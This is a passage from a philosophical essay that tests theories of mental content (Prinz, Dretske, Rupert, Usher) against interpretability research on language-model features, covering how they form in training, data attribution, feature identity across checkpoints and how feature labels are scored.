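A common tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them for each input. Each direction counts as a feature. To study when features form, researchers can use a crosscoder, which does the same for several saved copies of a model at once. For a given input, a feature has one level of activity shared by all the copies, but a separate direction in each. If the direction's length is near zero in one copy, the feature is effectively absent there.

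Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to 32 saved copies of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the random network, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form at about step 1,000 and reached full strength at various times after that, some abruptly and some gradually. Most of these later features lasted through more than 60% of the saved copies.

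By step 1,000, a Pythia model has processed about two billion text units. If N is a typical feature, the model had processed many thousands of mentions of dogs before N began to form. Ge and colleagues find that during this early period the network mainly learns how common each text unit is and which units tend to follow which. The first sentence about a dog presumably contributed a little to that learning, but it is hard to regard that sentence as the cause of N.

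The saved copies are also too far apart to identify a single batch. From step 1,000 onwards, Pythia's developers saved a copy every 1,000 steps. If N is missing from one copy and present in the next, it could have become detectable in any of the thousand batches between them.

Even with a copy from every step, the date would depend on how we look for N. In an experiment by He and colleagues, the one-billion-weight Pythia model was given the words "The keys to the cabinet". At step 1,000 it gave "is" a higher probability than "are" as the next word. But when the researchers passed the same internal state through the output weights of the finished model, "are" had the higher probability. A simple classifier could also tell from states like this one whether the subject was singular or plural, before the model's own outputs showed it. Researchers who looked only at outputs would therefore date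 N too late.

He and colleagues then trained small models on the same data in the same order, changing only how fast the output weights learned. When those weights learned faster, the outputs caught up with the internal states sooner. If we dated N's formation by the model's outputs, an engineer could change which batch counted as its first cause without changing the corpus. It would be odd if this adjustment could change what N is about.

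### Features that exist before training

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, found that features for single text units, such as "century", are present from the start of training. Even an untrained network turns each text unit into its own list of random numbers, so "century" produces different activity from every other unit. Automatic scores of feature interpretability don't even separate trained networks from random ones (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

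Some features that last until the end of training also seem to begin this way. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, followed about 50 long-lasting features in each of two Pythia models. By step 1,000, 73% were present in the smaller model and 59% in the larger. About a third in each model were weakly active at step 0, before training had changed any weights. Stecher and colleagues suggest that early training partly selects and strengthens what is already present by chance in the random weights. Features that responded to a wide range of inputs were the most likely to survive. In the smaller model, 43% of the broadest quarter at step 1,000 lasted to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter.

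They describe this evidence as correlational, and it has little bearing on features like N. Many of the long-lasting features respond to word endings, the openings of paragraphs or characters that a computer failed to decode. In the smaller model, disabling the 19 hardest to label raised the prediction error by 0.91 nats, though with a wide margin of uncertainty; the finished model's error is about 2.9 nats. Disabling the other 32 raised it by only 0.001. So the early features that affect this model's predictions most mostly have no obvious content.

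Still, a feature that starts in the random weights is a problem for Prinz. If a random-number generator caused it to form, then, like Swampman's concepts, it isn't about anything and never will be, however much the trained network relies on it. Prinz could reply that a weakly active precursor isn't yet the feature, and that the feature forms only when training has strengthened the precursor. This seems reasonable, but it brings back the arbitrary threshold.

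Dretske's later theory handles these features better, because it makes a state's content depend on why learning gave the state its role, as with the rat in the Skinner box. If training kept a random feature because it responded to something useful, its random origin needn't matter.

### From a word to something more general

Features tend to become more general as training goes on. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied which features mattered most for subject-verb agreement. After one billion tokens of training, a Pythia model relied on features for particular pieces of text, such as "-ans" in "vans", and for the singular noun "woman". After four billion, it had a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students". Features for whole grammatical classes, such as prepositions, became important later still. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model,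 early features were often specific to one language, but by the end of training several languages shared more of their most important features.

Ge and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

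Xu and colleagues tracked 256 features in a Pythia model and found that some switched from responding to one text unit to responding to another, or to a broader concept. A feature for the concept of user authentication, for example, might respond both to the word "authentication" and to code that checks a user's role.

Suppose N at first responded only to the word "dog", and later also to "puppy", "spaniel" and descriptions of barking animals. This case differs from Prinz's case of the alligator and the crocodiles. No alligator is a crocodile, but the passage that first caused N to form could be both an instance of the word "dog" and a piece of text about dogs. On the stricter reading of Prinz's covariation condition, members of a class must generally cause the concept. Text about dogs fails this condition while N doesn't respond to "puppy" or "spaniel", but meets it later. So Prinz can allow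 N's content to broaden even though its first cause stays the same.

But the word "dog" still generally triggers N, so the word also continues to meet both conditions. N would then be about the word as well as about dogs, just as the monarch concept remained partly about male monarchs. The result also depends on which passage happened to start N. If that passage contained the word "dog" but was about a hot dog, N could never come to be about dogs.

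When a feature moves from one text unit to an unrelated one, Prinz's theory faces the full alligator problem, and the feature isn't about either unit.

### Tracing a unit to its training examples

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), Chen, Luo and Pan provide the most direct evidence about what makes part of a network form. They studied attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Their main example is the induction head, which helps a model continue a repeated pattern. If "Peano" followed "Giuseppe" earlier in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Peano" the next time "Giuseppe" occurs.

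To estimate how much a training example z contributed to a head, they used an influence function:

influence of z = −(gradient of the error on z)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the head's score)

The score measures how well the head does its job, and H describes the curvature of the error with respect to the head's weights. The influence is positive if counting z more heavily in training would improve the score.

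Chen and colleagues then checked these estimates by retraining models with 14 to 160 million weights. The heads formed later or more weakly when they blocked learning from the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, and sooner when they repeated those examples. Doing the same with randomly chosen examples made little difference.

Some examples matter much more than others. In the smallest model, the top 10% supplied up to half of the total positive influence on induction heads. These examples included XML files, LaTeX source code and a meaningless string that repeated the same four letters.

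But no small group of examples was necessary. Models that missed the influential examples eventually developed heads about as strong as those in other models. Influential examples were also spread evenly through training. The researchers took some from steps 1,000 to 1,100 and others from steps 1,900 to 2,000, and both sets helped when inserted at steps 1,400 to 1,500, while the heads were forming. The heads kept developing even when the researchers blocked learning from 95% of the examples in that period. Chen and colleagues conclude that induction heads form by steady accumulation.

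This is the best evidence against looking for a single first cause. An example normally counts as causing a head to form only if the head wouldn't have formed without it, and probably no single example in these experiments passes that test. Prinz could say instead that repetitive text in general caused the head to form. That is true, but it summarises the effects of many examples from throughout the corpus. Assigning content on this basis would be more like using Dretske's learning period or Rupert's success rates than like using an incipient cause.

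These results may not carry over to N. An induction head isn't obviously about anything, and Chen and colleagues report only preliminary work on features from autoencoders. A feature for an obscure village might depend on a handful of documents, which would make its cause easier to identify. Chen and colleagues' method also counts only an example's direct effect on the head's own weights. Induction heads rely on other heads that attend to the previous position, and the method would miss the indirect effect of an example that improved those heads.

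A theorist who thinks that content depends on how a network uses its features might prefer to trace the causes of that use instead. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes a way to summarise a model's behaviour as a readable rule over its features and estimate which training examples changed the rule.

### One feature or two

To say what first caused a feature, we have to know when it began. That means knowing whether a feature in one saved copy of the network is the same as a feature in an earlier copy, which researchers decide in different ways.

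| Study | What makes it the same | Can it change what it responds to? |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The same place in the dictionary, with each new autoencoder starting from the previous one | Yes |
| Ge and colleagues, Bayazit and colleagues | One entry in a dictionary that covers all the copies | Hardly |
| Stecher and colleagues | A correlation of at least 0.5 between its activity in one copy and the next | Yes, gradually |
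| Chen and colleagues | The same attention head | Yes |

This may partly explain why Xu and colleagues report features that change, while Bayazit and colleagues mostly report features that fade and others that arise. In a crosscoder, a feature's activity for a given input is the same in every copy where the feature is present. If N broadened from a word to a subject, a crosscoder would tend to describe it as two features. Bayazit and colleagues warn against treating features as stable, humanlike concepts.

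The correlation rule has the opposite weakness. If a feature's activity in one copy correlates at 0.5 with its activity in the next, and that correlates at 0.5 with the copy after, the first and third may not correlate at all. A series of good matches could therefore link a feature for dogs to a feature for something unrelated. This doesn't seem to have happened to the long-lasting features that Stecher and colleagues followed, since their activity at step 1,000 already correlated highly with their final activity. But He and colleagues point out that matching features between separately fitted dictionaries is error-prone.

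Direction would be an even worse guide. Ge and colleagues found that after step 1,000, most features' directions were nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones. Xu and colleagues found that a feature's direction keeps drifting after its meaning has settled. If we identified features by direction, we would have to say most were replaced around step 1,000.

Prinz's own rule distinguishes proxytypes by the appearances they detect, which is close to the rule built into a crosscoder. Prinz's rule implies that N never changed from a feature for the word "dog" into a feature for text about dogs, because these were two features with separate first causes. But if the change was gradual, no training batch marks the start of the later feature. The same difficulty arises with the crocodile that was supposed to start John's new concept.

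A more basic problem is that, even within one saved copy, the features an autoencoder finds depend partly on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only these weights. The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their features for a Pythia model and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B. With nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so we can't dismiss them all as noise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a network's activity, not a list of the features the network truly uses.

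Suppose one autoencoder finds a feature for dogs, while another divides the same activity between a feature for pets and a feature for working animals. Each feature could have a different history, and there may be nothing in the network that determines which of them formed. In that case, there would be no fact about which feature was first caused, so Prinz's theory could not identify what caused it.

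Prinz could reply that some features are more robust than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappear in independently trained autoencoders carry most of the information needed to rebuild a network's activity and predict its outputs. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms. They still reflect something in the network, because different autoencoders find the same small group of directions and divide it up differently. Prinz can ask what caused N to form if N reappears every time. If only the group reappears, he would have to ask what caused the whole group to form, and the answer might include foxes and wolves as well as dogs.

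## What the statistical theories say about a network feature

To apply Rupert's or Usher's theory, researchers need to know how reliably N responds to things of different kinds, but not what first caused N. They can measure this reliability by running the network on a large sample of text.

Suppose the sample contains 100,000 passages, of which 1,000 are about dogs. Of these, 700 contain the word "dog", 200 are in French and contain "chien", and 100 describe a dog without using either word. Neither word occurs in any other passage. N fires (that is, it becomes active somewhere in the passage) on 95% of the "dog" passages, 98% of the "chien" passages and 40% of the rest. It also fires on 60 passages that aren't about dogs, which makes 961 firings in all. (The figures are invented.)

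| Possible content of N | Passages | Passages on which N fires | Forward probability | Backward probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The word "chien" | 200 | 196 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| The word "dog" | 700 | 665 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Either word | 900 | 861 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| A passage about dogs | 1,000 | 901 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Forward probability is highest for "chien", although most of N's firings have nothing to do with French. Backward probability is highest for passages about dogs, but only because the table leaves out broader candidates, such as passages about animals.

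The case for the subject over the words is also weak, because it rests on the 40 passages about dogs that contain neither word but still made N respond. If N had missed those, passages about dogs and passages with either word would have tied. The usual correlation coefficient is already slightly higher for the two words (0.93) than for the subject (0.92).

### Rupert's and Usher's verdicts

Nearly every passage makes some feature fire, so for a network, Rupert's success rates are the forward probabilities in the table. If we ignore his restriction to natural kinds, "chien" has the highest rate. Its lead over "dog" isn't statistically significant, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, but it would be highly significant with ten times as many passages and the same percentages. Training corpora are so large that almost any difference between two words would be significant,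 so Rupert can't use significance to exclude trivial differences here, as he could for a child who has met a few pigs. He would have to say that the rates are roughly equal and let N cover all of these passages.

On Usher's theory, N can't mean passages about dogs, because "chien" scores higher than they do on his first condition. Whether N means "chien" depends on his second condition, which compares N with the network's other features. If another feature fires only on "chien", it is a much better sign of that word than N is, so N has no content.

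Whether there is such a feature depends partly on the size of the feature dictionary that researchers choose. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) fitted three sparse autoencoders to one layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, producing dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. If we did the same for our network and only the largest dictionary had a separate feature for "chien", N would mean "chien" if we used either of the smaller dictionaries but nothing if we used the largest, although the network is the same. Usher could count only features that the network itself uses, but researchers haven't yet agreed on a list of those.

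### A passage about dogs is not a dog

Even if we accept the backward probabilities and find a reason to exclude broader candidates, N is still about passages. A librarian who shelves books about dogs together is sorting books, and the mental state that guides her could be about the books rather than about any animal. Forward probability also favours text, by the averaging proof.

The backward probability is lower for dogs themselves than for passages about them. Suppose a real dog helped to cause 600 of the 1,000 passages, and N fires on 540 of those. The backward probability for dogs is then 540/961, or 0.56.

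Rupert's restriction to natural kinds changes the result. It excludes both the words and passages about dogs, because properties like being about something don't appear in non-intentional sciences. Suppose that dogs also helped to cause 150 passages on other subjects, such as a writer's allergies, and that N fires on none of them. The success rate for dogs is then 540/750, or 72%. Suppose too that foxes helped to cause 300 passages, including 15 whose writers mistook the fox for a dog. If N fires on all 15 and on none of the others, the rate for foxes is 5%. On this theory, then, N refers to dogs, which is the answer most people would want.

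But nobody could look these figures up, because a corpus contains the passages and not their causes. Researchers can count how often N fires on text about dogs, but they can only guess how often a dog caused the text. The result also depends mostly on the restriction, as it did for retinal images.

Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and also on photographs of it, even though they had fitted the autoencoder to text alone. Suppose N likewise fires on 270 of 300 photographs of dogs. The backward probability for passages about dogs falls to 0.73, while for passages and photographs together it is 0.95. This is some evidence against saying that N is about words. But the class with the highest backward probability is still a class of inputs, and we would again need a reason to say that N is about the common source of the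 inputs rather than the inputs themselves.

### From the strongest examples to a label

Researchers who study features seldom cite theories of content, but the methods they use to name features rely on similar probabilities. They usually begin with the inputs that activate a feature most. Templeton and colleagues, for example, show samples from the top 20 inputs for each feature they discuss. If N responds most strongly to "chien", its top 20 passages could all be in French, and a researcher who looked no further would call it a feature for a French word.

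A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, complains that naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly gives a false sense of security. According to the post, most of the firings of the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature are irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues report that it fires more weakly on things such as other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. They are not very concerned about weak firings in general, because strong ones have the most effect on what the model does. That is a good reason to care about strong firings, but neither Rupert nor Usher takes into account how the model uses a feature.

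The post also points to a gap in the theories. Rupert and Usher assume that a tokening either happens or doesn't, but a feature can be active to any degree. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic studied a feature for Arabic script in a very small language model. When the feature was barely active, 25% of the text units were Arabic, but when it was strongly active, 98% were. If N's weakest firings don't count as tokenings, its backward probability for dogs may go up and its forward probability will go down. The theories need a threshold or some way of using degrees of activity, and Rupert and Usher had no reason to supply one.

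### Likelihood ratios, specificity and sensitivity

For the Arabic feature, the researchers used a method close to Usher's, measuring how much likelier Arabic text was when the feature fired than in general. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text and 81% of the text units on which the feature fired, so it was about 620 times likelier when the feature fired. In Usher's terms, that is 9.3 bits of mutual information.

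For N, the same ratio is 94 for passages about dogs, 99 for "dog" and 102 for "chien". The order matches that of the forward probabilities because the two ways of writing mutual information are equivalent. A large ratio shows that a label is good, but not that it is the best. Usher requires a comparison with every rival, but researchers usually test only the label they have in mind.

They can calculate the ratio for Arabic because a simple program can recognise the script. Templeton and colleagues say that the technique doesn't extend to more abstract features. They measure specificity, which for them means how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active. This is a backward probability. To estimate it, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 firings of each feature from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), and strong firings scored well.

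Other researchers use "specificity" in its ordinary statistical sense, for the share of negative cases that a test correctly rejects. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) defines it this way, and reports mean sensitivity and specificity of at least 88% when a language model judged whether activity fitted a feature's label. For rare subjects, specificity in this sense can be much higher than the backward probability. N fires on 60 of the 99,000 passages that aren't about dogs, so its specificity is 99.9%, while its backward probability is 94%. If N fired on 9,900 of those passages, its specificity would still be 90%, but its backward probability would be only 8%.

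Sensitivity, the share of relevant inputs on which a feature fires, is a forward probability. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure because they had no unbiased way to produce text on a given subject. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure it without using a label. They give a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, ask it to write 10 similar ones, and count how many also activate the feature. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges compared some of the passages that had failed to activate a feature with real examples and rated 79% of them indistinguishable. They gave the same rating to 83% of real examples.

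Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get larger. One known cause is that a specific feature can fire in place of a general one, so that a feature for mathematics doesn't fire when one for algebra does. If a poodle feature fired in place of N, N would fire on most passages about dogs but not on those about poodles. On a strict reading of the statistics, N would be about dogs other than poodles. That seems wrong, because dividing the passages about dogs between two features need not change what N means.

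### Scores for labels

In the standard automated method, one language model writes a label for a feature based on the text that activates it most strongly, and another model tests the label on new text in one of several ways. In simulation, the second model uses the label to predict how active the feature will be at each text unit, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In detection, it uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some text units marked and classifies whether the marked units fit the label.

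van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, report mean simulation scores between 0.57 and 0.71 for features of a small Pythia model, depending on the corpus. Mean detection scores were between 0.66 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. These figures are respectable but hardly show that the labels capture what the features respond to.

High scores can also be misleading. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of the model GPT-2 small. The testers had cropped most of the positive examples so that the feature's peak fell on the middle text unit. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle unit is marked scored 0.98, against 0.84 for the language models that had read the labels. The site hosting the tests hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. The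 result shows that someone could get an excellent score while knowing nothing about the feature, though it doesn't show that the models used this shortcut.

Chen also cut passages from ordinary web text at random points, which removes the clue. On these passages, one commercial model's simulation score averaged 0.33 over 49 features, and fell to 0.01 when Chen swapped the labels around, so the labels carry information. But a label can help a model predict a feature's activity without being the best candidate for the feature's content. For example, "dog" and "mentions of dogs in English or French" would both be useful labels for N.

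*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) sets out a test that addresses this choice. A language model classifies ten strong activations by whether a surface rule, such as an exact word, explains at least eight of them, or a concept best explains at least six. If N's ten examples were typical of all its firings, about seven would contain "dog" and nine would be about dogs, so N would probably count as responding to a concept. Without the French passages, "dog" would account for 87% of the firings, and N would probably count as responding to a word, even though the network would be the same. The cut-offs of six and eight are also arbitrary, and Dretske objected to any threshold below 1 for that reason.

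### Which passages to count

All these probabilities depend on the text over which researchers calculate them. Isaac (2018) points out that information in the mathematical sense is defined only relative to a probability distribution over events. A network has at least three obvious distributions: the training corpus, a test set, and whatever people give the network after its release.

Suppose the 60 stray passages are all error messages from one computer program. The table gives backward probabilities for N in four collections. The first is the sample described above, which we can treat as typical of the training corpus. The second is a test set with equal numbers of passages about dogs and other passages chosen at random. The third and fourth represent use after release, the third by French speakers who write "chien" in 80% of their passages about dogs, and the fourth by a company that answers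 questions about the program.

| Passages counted | About dogs | Contains "dog" | Contains "chien" | Error message |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training corpus | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Balanced test set | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| French speakers | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Software company | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

If backward probabilities in use after release determine N's content, N is about dogs for the French speakers and about error messages for the company. The forward probabilities for "dog" and "chien" don't change, but the forward probabilities for broader classes can, because they depend on the mix of passages within the class. For example, N fires on 90% of the corpus passages about dogs but on 92% of those the French speakers write.

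Somebody has to choose what goes in a test set, so it isn't a neutral context of the kind to which Usher appeals. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, explain why testers can't just draw passages at random. If a feature fires on only 0.01% of text units, a random sample may contain nothing that activates it. Testers therefore add examples that do, which helps them check a label but distorts the backward probabilities. The balanced test set makes N look like a perfect sign of dogs because it contains hardly any error messages. And a tester who wants equal numbers of passages about dogs and foxes has to know what the passages are about, so a naturalist would first have to explain the tester's thoughts.

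This leaves the training corpus, which seems the natural choice for a theory based on history. Rupert's success rates would count what N did when the network first processed each passage, including passages from before N had formed. Researchers who run a finished network on its training corpus measure its present responses to past inputs rather than its history.

This can change the result. Suppose "dog" and "chien" are spread evenly through the training, and N began to respond to "dog" after a tenth of it and to "chien" after two fifths. The historical rates are then 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.86, for "dog" and 0.98 × 0.6, or 0.59, for "chien". By these rates N is about "dog", although the finished network responds slightly better to "chien". "Dog" ranks first only because N happened to pick up English before French, and the same kind of accident caused trouble for Prinz.

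The choice of corpus matters in practice too. Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features on four collections: the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub. For simulation with the small Pythia model, only about 3% of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between features. They note that a feature that scores well on one collection and badly on another may be specific to one subject. This doesn't explain why the ten best features on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped no more than chance would predict, since both are general collections of web text.

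Some of that instability comes from sampling, because scores also changed when the researchers drew different examples from the same corpus. Sampling error matters less for a theory of content than the choice of distribution. A larger sample would reduce the error, but it wouldn't settle whether to count examples from the corpus or the questions people ask after release.

Isaac suggests using differences between distributions to give a naturalistic account of misrepresentation. Information theory assumes that a process is ergodic, which means roughly that frequencies over one long run match the underlying probabilities, and Isaac argues that violations of this assumption could explain error. For N, the training corpus might fix the content, and the software company's error messages would then produce mistakes because they come from a different distribution. This account of those cases is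 attractive, but N also fired on 60 error messages in the training corpus, and we would want to call those mistakes too.

### Features with unrelated triggers

Whether the 60 firings are mistakes depends on how many similar messages N ignored. If the corpus contains 6,000 such messages, N fires on 1% of them, and Rupert can treat the firings as errors. If it contains 64, N fires on 94%, a higher rate than for passages about dogs. N would then refer to both dogs and error messages under his clause for terms with more than one referent. On Usher's theory, dog-or-error-message still couldn't be the content, because its forward probability is 0.90, lower than the 0.98 for "chien".

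Zhang and Wang describe an imaginary feature of this kind, which fires on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles. In their survey of hundreds of sparse autoencoders, the features that accounted for the largest share of activity were systematically harder to interpret than the others. They warn that a dictionary can look good on average while its most active features respond to unrelated things. In such a dictionary, the statistical theories will tend to assign odd disjunctive contents, or none, to the features that matter most.

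A feature with many triggers may still have a single subject. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fires on a misspelled variable in Python, on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, on division by zero, and on invalid input to a function. It doesn't fire on a misspelled word in ordinary English. They concluded that it represents errors in code. When they made it highly active while the model read correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value, the model ignored a real mistake. These experiments are better evidence of a single subject than the list of triggers is, but they concern the feature's effects. A theorist who used them to determine what the feature represents would be appealing to function, as Artiga and Sebastián recommend.

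It may also be wrong to describe N's content as disjunctive. A concept of jade can cover two minerals at once, but the word "bat" means an animal in some uses and a piece of sporting equipment in others. If N is like "bat", it means dogs in one setting and error messages in another. As they stand, Rupert's and Usher's theories don't allow this, because they assign content to a type of state rather than to each occurrence of it.

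They could count combinations of features instead. Templeton and colleagues found that, on average, up to about 300 features were active at a time, so N rarely fires alone. N together with a feature for computer code might mean error message, and N together with a feature for animals might mean dog. This works well if N fires on 60 of 64 error messages. But if it fires on 60 of 6,000, the combination of N and the code feature still occurs only with error messages, so it means error message and is right every time. The firings we wanted to call mistakes would no longer be mistakes, and the theory would avoid the disjunction problem only by losing its account of error.
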